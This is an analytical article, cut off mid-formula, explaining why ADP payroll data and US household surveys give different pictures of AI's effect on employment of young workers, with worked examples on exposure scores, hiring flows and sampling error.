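# Why surveys and payroll data disagree about AI replacing work, and which to trust

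## What replacement means, and which data could show it

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images on request. It reached a wide public in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Economists have been trying since then to find out whether it takes work away from people. Most of their evidence comes from the United States, and the findings are hard to reconcile.

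*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms, to study jobs exposed to AI, meaning jobs with many tasks that AI could speed up. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs. In the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey of households, the same paper found a gap about a sixth as large as in the ADP records for the same two years, too small to tell apart from chance. Few executives or workers report losses either. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and more than 90% saw no effect of AI on employment at their own firms over three years. *ChatGPT said you’d lose your jobs right now* (Dixon, 2026) surveyed 1,250 American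 workers, and about 95% said they had not lost a job to AI.

People often treat two different disagreements as one. The first is over how many young people work in exposed jobs. ADP's files and the household surveys give different figures, and only one can be right for the country as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that settling this would take frequent records on every job in the economy, with each worker's age and occupation. Without such records, we can't rule out that both counts are accurate for the people they cover, since young workers whom ADP's clients no longer hire may find similar jobs at firms outside the ADP sample.

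The other disagreement is between counts of jobs and the reasons people give for changes in them. A payroll file can show that a firm employs eight junior programmers where it used to employ ten, but it doesn't record why. Executives and workers do give reasons, but these can overstate or understate AI's role. Dixon concedes that workers can hardly know for sure whether AI cost them a job. Executives may have a motive to exaggerate. According to a review from Brookings, a Washington research institute, a chief executive can more proudly blame AI for a hiring freeze than admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic.

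A count of jobs and an employer's judgment about AI's effect on them can also differ without either being wrong. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them held the jobs more exposed to AI in late 2022. A 19% shortfall among those exposed young workers is about one job in every hundred across the whole sample. If the shortfall were spread evenly, a firm of 100 people would have one unfilled junior post, and its head could easily answer "no effect" in good faith.

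### Displacement without a layoff

Displacement is a fall in the work available to people because a technology now does it, whether employers lay people off or never hire them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at one point use the word more narrowly, for people who lose a job they already hold. A graduate whom nobody hires may be displaced under the first definition but not under the narrower one.

Work can also move to AI without anyone losing a job. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20% of 1,106 employed adults surveyed said AI now handles at least one task they used to give to a coworker or contractor. Those coworkers may now be doing other work.

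A firm can shrink without laying anyone off. The number of people on its payroll on a given day is a stock. Hires and separations (people who quit, retire or lose their jobs) are flows, and the stock changes only by the difference between them. For example, a firm has 100 employees, and each year 20 leave for ordinary reasons and 20 are hired. It then buys AI tools and stops replacing people who leave. After one year it has 80 employees, and if a fifth of those leave in the second year, it has 64. Its separation rate is still 20%, and each of the 36 people who left could truthfully say that they didn't lose their job to AI. The people who lost out are the 40 whom the firm would otherwise have hired over those two years, and they can't know that they would have been hired.

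A hiring stop also hits the young first, even if nobody intends it. If an office recruits people at 22 and then stops recruiting, after four years it has no workers aged 22 to 25, while most of those who were 42 still work there. Employment of young people therefore responds strongly to changes in hiring, but it doesn't show whether AI caused them, because a slowdown with any other cause would shrink the same group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that a general slowdown would hit this age group harder in exposed jobs, which more often require a degree and so have more entrants who start at 22 or later. They respond that hiring of young people into exposed jobs has fallen below the rate needed to keep the group at its usual size, which did not happen to other workers.

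Job totals hide much of this. A gross change counts only the jobs lost or only the jobs gained. A net change is the gains minus the losses. Some employers cut jobs while others add them. In early 2026, 21% of employees told the polling company Gallup that their employer was cutting staff, and 34% said it was expanding (James and Pendell, 2026, *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*). The monthly jobs number in the news is a net figure, so it would not change if AI removed 50,000 customer service jobs while hospitals added 50,000 nurses.

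Displacement can happen without headcount falling. Suppose the firm of 100 had planned to grow to 110, and AI let it stay at 100. Software now does ten jobs' worth of work, but the payroll still shows 100 people. No data source records what would have happened without AI, so researchers use a comparison group instead. The 19% figure is a kept-pace gap, which measures how far employment in exposed jobs is below where it would be had it grown as fast as employment in less exposed jobs. The measure is only as reliable as the comparison group, because a building boom that raised employment in less exposed jobs would widen the gap, as would a slump in programming.

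### What an exposure score measures

To compute such a gap, researchers first have to sort occupations by AI exposure. The ADP study relies mainly on scores from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024). The paper uses O\*NET, a US database that breaks about a thousand occupations down into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, labeled each task by whether access to a language model would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half, at the same quality.

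A task scores 1 if the chatbot alone would do that, 0.5 if it would take additional software built on top of the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score, β (beta), is the average over its tasks, with core tasks counting double:

β = (share of tasks scoring 1) + 0.5 × (share of tasks that need added software)

Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks. The chatbot alone would halve the time for three of them, and the chatbot with added software would halve it for four more. The occupation's β is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Researchers rank occupations by β and divide them into five groups, the exposure quintiles.

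Eloundou and colleagues use the score as a rough proxy for how much AI might change an occupation. The calculation doesn't include job losses, and they leave open whether AI would help the occupation's workers or replace them. If programmers can write code in half the time, their employer may keep half as many of them or sell twice as much software. The outcome depends on how much more software customers would buy at a lower price, but β is the same either way. The scores are also imprecise. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on about two thirds of their β ratings, and one version gave barbers reasonably high exposure.

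The Anthropic Economic Index measures how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic samples conversations, uses software to match each one to an O\*NET task, and calculates the share that belongs to each occupation. It also separates conversations in which the user hands over a whole task from those in which the user works through it with Claude. Usage is far below β. Anthropic researchers reported in 2026 that language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, while recorded use of Claude covered 33%. According to Brookings, several clerical and office occupations also score high on exposure but low on usage.

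Usage shares do not count lost jobs either. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its June report on the Index that it cannot conclusively identify users' occupations. A conversation about bookkeeping may come from an accountant or from a café owner who never employed one. Claude's users are also not representative of American workers. Computer and mathematical work accounts for roughly 30% of usage but 4% of American employment. Researchers can use either kind of score to decide where to look for displacement, but they need employment data to find out whether any has occurred.

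### Where the employment numbers come from

The best-known source, the official Current Employment Statistics (CES), is a survey of employers that produces the headline jobs number each month. It is commonly called the "payroll survey", and many readers mistake it for a tally of payrolls. Employers do file returns on nearly everyone they pay, but only once a quarter, and the returns are due a month after the quarter ends, according to the Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports*. For a monthly figure, the government therefore asks a sample of employers and weights their answers. If the sample includes two of the 100 employers in a given state, industry and size class, each of the two stands for 50. The share of employers who respond fell from 61% in April 2015 to 42.6% in March 2025.

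The CES figures come out quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the July 2025 figures on 1 August, in *The Employment Situation* (2025). The bureau then revises each estimate twice and, once a year, corrects the series against a near-complete count from employers' filings, a step called benchmarking. But the CES reports employment by industry and place, not by age or occupation, so it could not show a gap among young workers in exposed jobs, however large its sample.

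The Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate, does cover age and occupation. It also includes the self-employed, whom the CES leaves out. The CPS counts people and the CES counts jobs, so someone with two jobs appears once in the CPS and twice in the CES, according to FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service. But the CPS has a smaller sample, and so more sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from observing only some people or firms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the smallest monthly change in total employment that it can distinguish from chance at about 136,000 in the CES and about 600,000 in the CPS. For a narrow group such as 23-year-old programmers, the CPS samples very few people. In *AI and Labor Markets*, Chandar (2025) gives this as a reason for using payroll data.

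A larger sample does not reduce non-sampling error, which comes from missing groups, wrong answers, miscoded jobs or bad weights. ADP's files cover millions of workers and record directly who is on the payroll, but they include only firms that chose ADP.

The table gives the main sources, with the delay between the period a source covers and the publication of results.

| Source | Coverage | Age and occupation | Frequency | Delay |
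|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP payroll records, as in the 2026 study | 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of client firms | Both, though about 30% of job titles are missing | Monthly | About two months (June data in August) |
| Employer payroll survey (CES) | Jobs at about 121,000 businesses and agencies | Neither | Monthly | About three weeks, then revisions |
| Current Population Survey (CPS) | People aged 16 and over in about 60,000 households | Both, but very few people in narrow groups | Monthly | About three weeks |
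| American Community Survey (ACS) | People in a much larger sample of households | Both | Yearly | Long: in August 2026 the newest year was 2024 |
| Unemployment insurance wage records, which employers file with their state | Nearly all employees, but no contractors or gig workers | Age through links to other records; usually no occupation | Quarterly | At least a month for the filings, several more for statistics |
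| Census Bureau's business survey | Firms; about 16% of those asked respond | Neither | Every two weeks | A few weeks |
| Worker polls | Often 1,000 or so people, sometimes only those with a job | Both, if the pollster asks | One-off or quarterly | Under four weeks for Dixon's poll |
| Layoff announcements | Job cuts that employers make public | Rarely either | As employers announce them | Little or none; many come before the cuts |

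The firm of 100 that stopped replacing its leavers would barely register in most of these sources. It would not appear in layoff announcements or in a poll that asks people whether they lost a job to AI. State wage records would show the fall in headcount some months late, but not which occupations had shrunk. ADP's files would show it within about two months, by age and job title, if the firm was a client. The CPS could in principle include the 40 people the firm never hired. But many young people new to the labor market have no listed occupation in that survey, as Anthropic researchers note, and these people may stop looking for work instead of appearing as unemployed. Others go back to school or take a different job, so the survey counts them as students or shop assistants, and nothing in their answers connects them with a programming job that a firm never advertised.

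## Payroll company records: the ADP study

ADP runs payroll for employers of more than 26 million people, about one in six American workers. When a client pays its staff, ADP records each person's pay and usually their job title. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used part of these records to count young workers in jobs exposed to AI each month from January 2021 to June 2026.

The researchers kept only firms with pay records in every one of the 66 months, which statisticians call a balanced panel, because payroll companies gain and lose clients all the time. If a bank with 5,000 employees moved its payroll to ADP in 2024, a raw count would treat 5,000 existing jobs as new. In the remaining firms, they counted between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees under 70 each month. ADP Research, the company's economics arm, says the similar sample behind its monthly dashboard with Stanford covers 25,000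 employers. To study the years before the pandemic, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a smaller panel of firms that goes back to January 2018.

To assign each worker an occupation, ADP's researchers match the company's more than 7,000 standardized job titles, such as "Search engine optimization specialist", to government occupation codes, using the job description and the industry. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attach the β score to each code and sort the occupations into exposure quintiles. The lowest quintile includes warehouse laborers, housekeepers and plumbers, the middle one includes registered nurses and truck drivers, and the highest includes customer service representatives, accountants, software developers and chief executives.

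Finally, they divide workers into six age bands, from 22–25 to 50 and over. For each combination of age and exposure, they express employment as a multiple of its level in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. In the November 2025 version of the study, the youngest band alone had 250,000 to 350,000 workers a month, compared with about 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages in the CPS.

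### Calculating the gap

By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed quintiles had fallen about 11%, to 0.89 of its starting level. In the other three quintiles, employment of the same age group had grown about 10%, to 1.10. The kept-pace gap is the shortfall of the first group relative to the second:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19, or 19%

Suppose 1,000 young people held exposed jobs at these firms in November 2022. If their number had grown as fast as that of their peers, there would now be 1,100 of them. There are 890, so 210 are missing, which is 19% of 1,100. Of those 210, 110 are jobs that existed in 2022 and 100 are growth that didn't happen. Nearly half of the headline figure therefore depends on the assumption that exposed jobs would otherwise have grown as fast as jobs in warehouses, kitchens and hospitals.

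Total employment at the panel's firms also rose faster than US nonfarm payrolls over the period, by 6.3% against 3.1%, perhaps because the panel includes only firms that survived for five and a half years. The 1.10 and the 0.89 are therefore probably both too high for the country as a whole. If they are too high by the same proportion, the error cancels out of their ratio. It would not cancel if, for example, the surviving firms had expanded their warehouses more than their offices.

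The gap appears across many occupations, not just a few large ones. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds rose in about 60% of the least exposed occupations and in about 30% of the most exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed quintile in the panel that starts in 2018, and 19 points lower in the panel that starts in 2021. Excluding all computer occupations barely changes the 19-point figure.

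### Older workers, total employment and pay

Among workers over 30, exposure makes little difference. In every older age band, the most and least exposed quintiles differ by about three points or less, in either direction, and chance could explain all of these differences. People aged 26 to 30 fall in between, with a gap of about 5 points in the longer panel, which could be chance, and about 7 points in the shorter one, which probably isn't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fairly say that experienced workers show no comparable gap, but the pattern doesn't stop abruptly at 25.

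The fall in exposed jobs among young workers hardly shows in total employment, which rose about 6% across the whole panel and about 4% in the most exposed quintile. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list the absence of widespread job displacement as the first of their six findings. Even among 22- to 25-year-olds, total employment fell by only 2%. The 11% fall in exposed jobs lowered that total by about 6 points, but growth in less exposed jobs added back about 4.

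Pay has not diverged much between more and less exposed jobs. Average pay can be misleading because a firm that stops hiring juniors is left with longer-serving, better-paid staff, so its average salary can rise without anyone getting a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who stayed in their jobs and at new hires. Among stayers, base pay after inflation grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Among young new hires, starting pay had no obvious relation to exposure. These differences were small compared with the employment gap of about 20 points.

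The ADP pay records cover only base pay. They leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions, tips and company shares, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge are largest in the exposed, well-paid occupations. If a software firm halved its junior engineers' share grants, the records would show no change. Salaries also tend to adjust slowly, so flat base pay is weak evidence that demand for these workers has held up.

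### Uses that automate and uses that complement

Employers could use AI to do a junior's work or to help the junior do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the Anthropic Economic Index to separate the two. They treat conversations in which the user gives Claude a whole task as automation and those in which the user works with Claude as complementary use, and each occupation gets a score for both.

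They then relate these scores, together with overall usage, to employment growth. For young workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in an occupation one standard deviation above average in automation (very roughly, one in the top sixth) than in an average one. With later releases of the Index, the difference is about 8 points. The relationship weakens with age and is close to zero for workers over 40. Complementary use has no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but it is associated with growth about 2 points higher for workers aged 41 to 49.

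Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this age pattern their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting jobs. The pattern fits the idea that AI replaces what people learn from books and courses, most of what a new graduate has to offer, and makes experience more valuable. But the scores, like the Index, may reflect use by people outside the occupation, and some classifications look odd. In the March 2025 data, general maintenance and repair work is among the occupations with the most complementary use, although most of it involves pipes and wiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report similar results after dropping occupations in which people rarely use Claude, which partly addresses these concerns.

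### Hiring and separations

Payroll files can also show whether the exposed group shrank because of fewer hires or more separations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a firm pays someone it did not pay the month before, and a separation when it stops paying someone. They divide the twelve-month total of each by the headcount a year earlier.

Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022, for all ages and in both the most and the least exposed jobs. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed quintile as in the least exposed. If firms had been dismissing large numbers of young programmers and clerks, separations in those jobs should have risen, or at least fallen less. The difference is in hiring, where a gap opened after 2022 between young workers in more and less exposed jobs. Young workers can also leave a group by turning 26 or by moving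 to an occupation in another quintile, but neither flow changed much.

A group can shrink even when fewer people leave it, if hiring falls by more than departures. An invented example starts with 1,000 young workers in exposed jobs. In a normal year, employers hire 550 people, 300 leave their firms and 250 turn 26, so the group stays at 1,000. If hiring then drops to 470 and departures to 250, while another 250 people turn 26, the group ends the year at 970, even though 50 fewer people left their firms. A fall of 3% a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release comes to about 10%, close to the fall in the ADP files. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that actual employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs also fell 3% in the year to July 2026, the 34th month in a row with a year-on-year fall.

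Anyone looking for AI layoffs is therefore likely to miss most of what the ADP study found. It is more useful to ask an employer how many 22-year-olds it hired this year compared with 2022.

The result does not rule out layoffs, though, because the data shows only that someone has left a firm's payroll, not whether they quit or were dismissed. Workers tend to quit less when new jobs are hard to find, so a drop in quits could hide a rise in dismissals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also caution that hiring and exits affect each other. If fewer people quit, firms have fewer posts to refill, so they hire less. But that alone would leave the number of staff unchanged, and here it fell by 11%.

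A hiring shortfall should also move up the age bands over time. Someone who wasn't hired at 24 in 2023 was 27 in 2026 and may still not work in an exposed occupation. That could explain part of the smaller gap among 26- to 30-year-olds. If so, that gap should grow over the next few years even if hiring of new graduates stops getting worse.

### How 13% became 19%

In August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a headline relative decline of 13%, using data to July. They reported 16% in November 2025, with data to September, and 19% in August 2026, with data to June. The 19% figure measures something different from the first two, so the three can't be read as a steady increase.

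The 2025 figures came from a regression that compares jobs inside the same firm. If young programmers work mostly at firms that were in trouble anyway, for example because borrowing had become expensive, a raw comparison would make those firms' problems look like an effect of AI exposure. The regression removes anything that affects all jobs in a firm equally in a given month. It then shows whether the firm's exposed jobs for young people did worse than its least exposed ones.

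The 19% is the kept-pace gap, with no adjustment for what happened to each firm. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) applies the same measure to the earlier data and finds a gap of 15% for July 2025. The gap therefore grew by 4 points over eleven months, and the 6-point difference between the first headline figure and the latest overstates the increase. The choice of measure matters at least as much as the passage of time. For July 2025, the ADP files showed a 13% decline within firms and a 15% kept-pace gap. ADP Research described the same first study with a third figure, a 6% fall in the number of young workers in highly exposed jobs.

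Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they prefer the new measure because it requires no modeling choices. But in the 2026 version they also improved the matching of ADP's occupation codes to exposure scores and filled in many missing occupations, and the within-firm estimates changed a lot, although the raw pattern held. The table shows the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds relative to the least exposed quintile, in log points, which are close to percentages when changes are small. The p-value is the probability of seeing an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no real difference.

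| Within-firm estimate | Most exposed quintile | Fourth quintile |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 version, mostly larger firms | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −10.5 (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026 version, same selection rules | −5.3 (p = 0.26) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026 version, nearly all firms | −6.8 (p = 0.03) | −11.3 (p = 0.003) |

Under the original rules, the estimate for the most exposed jobs fell by more than half and is no longer distinguishable from zero, even though the new data include eleven more months in which the raw gap widened. The estimate for the fourth quintile held up and is now the larger of the two, which doesn't fit well with the simple idea that more exposure means fewer jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues disclose all of this and write that it raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused.

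The within-firm figures are also much smaller than the raw ones. In the panel that starts in 2021, employment of young workers grew 19 points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. Within firms, the difference is about 7 points. The comparison is rough because the two calculations weight firms and occupations differently, but it suggests that much of the gap comes from differences between firms. Firms with many young people in exposed jobs have grown less than those with few. AI could explain this too, if those firms are the ones that adopted it, but so could anything else that slowed their growth.

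### What the records leave out

In 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues dropped the roughly 30% of workers whose job titles are missing. They now fill in each missing title with the worker's last recorded occupation or, if there is none, the next one. They say they can't prove that titles go missing at random, but the share of missing titles follows similar trends in all age groups, and the main pattern appears with or without the filled-in titles. However, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile is 12% below its 2022 level with the titles filled in and 8% below without them. That is a large difference to get from a data-cleaning rule, and another reason not to treat 19% as a precise figure.

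The panel is also unrepresentative of American employers. Very few of its firms have fewer than ten employees. Manufacturing and wholesale firms are overrepresented, retailers and restaurants are underrepresented, and a larger share of the jobs is exposed to AI than in the national household surveys. Because the gap compares growth rates, having more exposed jobs doesn't automatically widen it. But it does make the 19% a misleading basis for estimating how many jobs are missing nationally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against that kind of extrapolation, partly because the gap is much smaller in the ACS.

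The panel starts in January 2021, so it excludes every company founded since then, and some of the young workers missing from the data may be at start-ups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar pattern when they let firms enter and leave the sample. But client turnover at ADP clearly distorts that looser sample, whose total employment fell 3.7% while national employment grew, and a new business with four employees is unlikely to appear in either sample. Brynjolfsson's team concedes that the question needs more work but points to early research suggesting that start-ups built around AI are smaller and hire more senior people, and so might not absorb many graduates.

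ADP removes the firms' names before the researchers see the data, so they can't check whether firms that bought AI tools stopped hiring juniors, which would be a far more direct test than comparing occupations. Instead, they group states by how much people there use Claude. In the states with the heaviest use, employment of young people in the most exposed quintile fell about 19%, and the fall was smallest where use was lowest. This is consistent with AI being responsible. But the decline was also steepest in the West, at about 21% compared with 7% in the South, and a slump in the technology industry could produce the same regional pattern.

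Other economists can't rerun the analysis on the original files, which belong to ADP, but they can download results by occupation, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues share their code on request. ADP also sponsors the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, through the lab's corporate affiliate program, and pays for a separate research project there. It may review the paper before publication, but only to prevent the release of confidential information. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the lab and ADP Research had expanded their partnership. The paper discloses its funding, and ADP has no obvious reason to prefer a large gap to a small one. But the company does benefit when people treat its files as a good guide to the American economy, and the study is weakest on whether they are.

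*How representative is ADP employment data?*, also by Brynjolfsson and published by ADP, compares ADP's clients with the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW), a government count that covers more than 95% of US jobs. Employers with fewer than 50 people account for 32% of the workers in ADP's data and 44% in the QCEW. ADP's data is much closer to the QCEW on this measure than the government's monthly employer survey is, where such firms make up under 3% of the sample. Manufacturers account for 9% of ADP's payroll accounts but 3.5% of US workplaces. ADP's clients also tend to grow faster than other firms, perhaps because companies that outsource their payroll are more profitable.

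To correct for these differences in its monthly National Employment Report, ADP reweights its data by industry, state and firm size, and adjusts growth rates to match the census. The government revised its estimate of job growth for the first half of 2025 down by about 488,000, which left it only 14,000 jobs above ADP's corrected estimate. Brynjolfsson concludes that the report is representative overall.

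However, that conclusion applies to the reweighted total. The 19% comes from plain headcounts in a selected panel of ADP's clients, for which Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe no such correction. The census can't show whether ADP's clients employ a typical mix of ages and occupations, because it records neither. ADP's total could match the census exactly even if its clients employed an unusual mix of 23-year-old accountants and warehouse workers. Checking for that requires a national source that records both age and occupation, and the only large ones are the household surveys.

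## Household surveys, and why they show a smaller gap

The Current Population Survey (CPS) finds people through their households rather than their employers, so it can reach young people whether they work for an ADP client, a small start-up or themselves, or have no job. The Census Bureau conducts it for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, sampling about 60,000 households a month. Interviewers ask whether each person aged 16 or over worked during a specific week and, if not, whether they looked for a job in the previous four weeks. People who did neither are outside the labor force and don't count as unemployed.

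Each household takes part for four months, stops for eight and returns for another four. Three quarters of the households in any month also took part the month before, which makes estimates of monthly change less noisy, and economists can compare people's answers a year apart. But interviewers return to the same address and don't follow people who move. If a 23-year-old leaves for a job in Denver, she drops out of the sample and the next tenant takes her place.

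One adult usually answers for the whole household. A father may know that his daughter works in marketing, but not whether she is an analyst or an assistant, or whether she applied for any jobs last month. Census Bureau staff turn the job descriptions into occupation codes, which determine each worker's exposure quintile. Random coding errors make the groups look more alike than they are. If a tenth of the workers in each of two equally large groups really belong in the other, a true 20-point difference in employment growth is measured as 16 points. ADP's codes also contain errors, but they are based on the employer's own job title.

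Each person in the sample gets a weight, so that the sample adds up to outside estimates of the population by age, sex, race and state. An employed person in the CPS stands for more than 3,000 others, and any error in the population estimates also affects the employment totals. In January 2025 the Bureau raised its estimate of the population aged 16 and over by nearly 3 million, largely to account for recent immigrants, but did not revise earlier months. Comparisons of the number of people employed in 2024 and 2025 have to allow for that jump.

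About two thirds of households responded in 2025, down from about nine in ten in the early 2010s. Weights can correct the share of 24-year-old men in Ohio in the sample, but they don't help if the men who answer are more likely to have a steady job than those who don't answer.

The household survey also has no data for October 2025, because the federal government was shut down from 1 October to 12 November and the Bureau could not collect the answers afterwards. The United States therefore has no official unemployment rate for that month, and nobody can use the survey to follow workers from October 2024 to October 2025.

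### What researchers have found in the CPS

Most CPS studies of AI pool workers of all ages, and they find very little effect. The best-known is a regularly updated tracker from the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center. In a Brookings article about their first report, the team wrote that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had barely moved since ChatGPT's release. They also found no sign that the unemployed increasingly came from exposed jobs. Fortune (2026) reported in February that people from highly exposed jobs weren't staying unemployed for longer either, and that the mix of occupations was not changing fast enough to signal a massive shift. The lab's update of 14 October still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

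A plain comparison could miss a real effect. If exposed jobs would have grown faster than others without AI, AI could have slowed them to the average, and the two lines on the chart would look the same. Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn tried to correct for this in the lab's follow-up, *What We Do and Don't Know About How AI Is Affecting the Labor Market* (2026), by accounting for underlying differences between exposed and other occupations. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), they also found no evidence that exposure is related to changes in total employment.

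Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization in Washington, searched more widely in *AI and Jobs* (2025). They ranked occupations mainly by a 2021 index that scores jobs' exposure to AI by the abilities they require. Genetic counselors and financial examiners rank near the top, and dancers and construction helpers near the bottom. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth, the opposite of what AI job losses would produce.

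They then used answers given a year apart to check whether people in the most exposed jobs had become more likely to leave the labor force or switch to less exposed occupations, since displaced workers might do either instead of becoming unemployed. Neither had become more common since 2022. Some of the recorded switches are false, because interviewers ask about the job afresh when a household returns after its eight-month break, and the same job can be described differently. This inflates the number of switches in every year, but it shouldn't hide a rising trend.

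Eckhardt and Goldschlag also found that unemployment had risen slightly among young workers and recent graduates, whether or not their jobs were exposed. They then repeated the main analyses with other exposure scores. On two of the five scores, unemployment rose slightly more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else, by about 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. The 0.2-point difference comes from GPT-4's β, the score that the ADP study relies on. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, has since extended Eckhardt and Goldschlag's main unemployment series to 2026 and sees a broad softening of the job market rather than losses driven by AI.

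*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) is the most recent of these studies and focuses most closely on new entrants. It covers people aged 22 to 25 who have a bachelor's degree and have left school. Their unemployment rate is nearly two points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, because new graduates start looking for work then. Fairlie and Wu therefore compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers, and recent graduates with older graduates and young people without a degree. They found no significant rise in unemployment on either comparison. They also counted graduates who say they want a job but haven't been searching, which adds almost two points to the rate, and still found no significant rise in 2026.

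This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the graduate job market. It is weaker evidence against the ADP finding, because a graduate who can't find work as an analyst and takes a shop job instead still counts as employed. Young people without a degree are also a less useful comparison group if they are struggling to find work for unrelated reasons.

Before co-writing the ADP study, Chandar used the CPS for *Tracking Employment in AI-Exposed Jobs* (2025), which found no major disruption in the most exposed jobs across the economy. When Thompson asked in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* why the later study came out differently, Chandar pointed to the small samples in the CPS. But the two studies also asked different questions, and their results don't conflict, since the ADP study too found no widespread losses among workers of all ages.

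### Which outcome to measure

Many of these studies use the unemployment rate, which can fall because people stop looking for work. Suppose that of 100 young people, 80 work, 5 are looking for work and 15 are doing neither. The unemployment rate is 5 out of 85, or 5.9%. If four of the five give up looking, it drops to 1 out of 81, or 1.2%, although nobody has found a job. The employment rate, the share of all 100 who work, stays at 80%.

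Ozimek and Goldschlag argue in *AI and Young-adult Jobs* (March 2026) that the unemployment rate has misled people about recent graduates. It rose more for graduates than for young people without degrees, which many commentators took as a sign of AI's effect. But over the previous year, young people without degrees were more likely than graduates to have stopped looking for work, and so were no longer counted as unemployed. Employment rates fell for both groups, if anything slightly more for those without degrees. Leaving out people who were still studying made almost no difference.

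They conclude that the puzzle is about young people in general, not graduates in particular. AI could be hurting young people without degrees too, but they point out that call center and data entry workers made up only about 3% of employed 22- to 25-year-olds before ChatGPT, too few to explain a general decline.

The argument is sound, and it counts against the popular story about computer science graduates. But the employment rate also has a limitation, because it doesn't measure which jobs people do. If every young bookkeeper became a waiter, the rate wouldn't change. The ADP study found roughly this kind of shift, with 11% fewer young people in exposed jobs, 10% more in other jobs, and a total that hardly changed.

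Counting people by occupation would reveal such a shift only if the totals are reliable, and population revisions can change them. For the ACS, the Census Bureau advises researchers to compare percentages and rates across years, where possible, instead of totals. The share of employed young people who work in exposed jobs would also reveal the shift, without relying on totals. Based on the growth figures above, this share fell in the ADP files from about 57% in November 2022 to about 52% in June 2026.

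### Could the CPS detect the ADP gap?

Whether the CPS results contradict the ADP study depends on how large its gap would look in the CPS. Among workers of all ages, it comes to roughly one job in a hundred. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab puts young workers' share of jobs in the ADP dashboard sample at 7.4%, which allows a closer estimate when combined with the 57% of them in exposed jobs and the 21 missing for every 100 of those:

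0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 0.009, or 0.9% of all employment

The ADP panel isn't representative of the whole country, but if it were, 0.9% would be about 1.4 million of the roughly 160 million employed people. Spread over the 43 months from November 2022 to June 2026, that is about 33,000 a month, far below the roughly 600,000 needed to distinguish a change from chance in the CPS.

The gap would be nearly as hard to find in studies that sort workers by exposure but not by age. The Yale tracker, for example, follows the share of all workers in exposed jobs. If the mix of jobs matched the ADP panel's, the changes among young workers would have lowered that share by about 0.4 percentage points in three and a half years, which would look flat on a chart.

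A similar calculation works for unemployment. Young workers held about 6% of the exposed jobs in the ADP sample, so the missing young workers equal about 1.3% of exposed employment. If all of them were unemployed and listed under an exposed occupation, the unemployment rate for exposed jobs would be about 1.3 points higher. But most are probably working elsewhere, studying or listed without an occupation. If a quarter were counted as unemployed in exposed occupations, the rise would be about 0.3 points. Eckhardt and Goldschlag call the differences they found on two of their scores "really quite small", and they are, but an effect as large as the one in the ADP files could easily look that small in their data. This doesn't show that AI caused those differences, and their data end before the ADP gap reached its current size.

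A CPS study of young workers alone has a better chance. As a rule of thumb, a sample count of *n* people has a random error of about 1/√*n*, so a count of 100 is typically off by 10% and a count of 2,500 by 2%. A gap between two groups depends on four counts, one for each group at the start and at the end. Doubling the combined error gives a margin that the truth should fall within 95% of the time:

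margin ≈ 2 × √(2/*n*₁ + 2/*n*₂)

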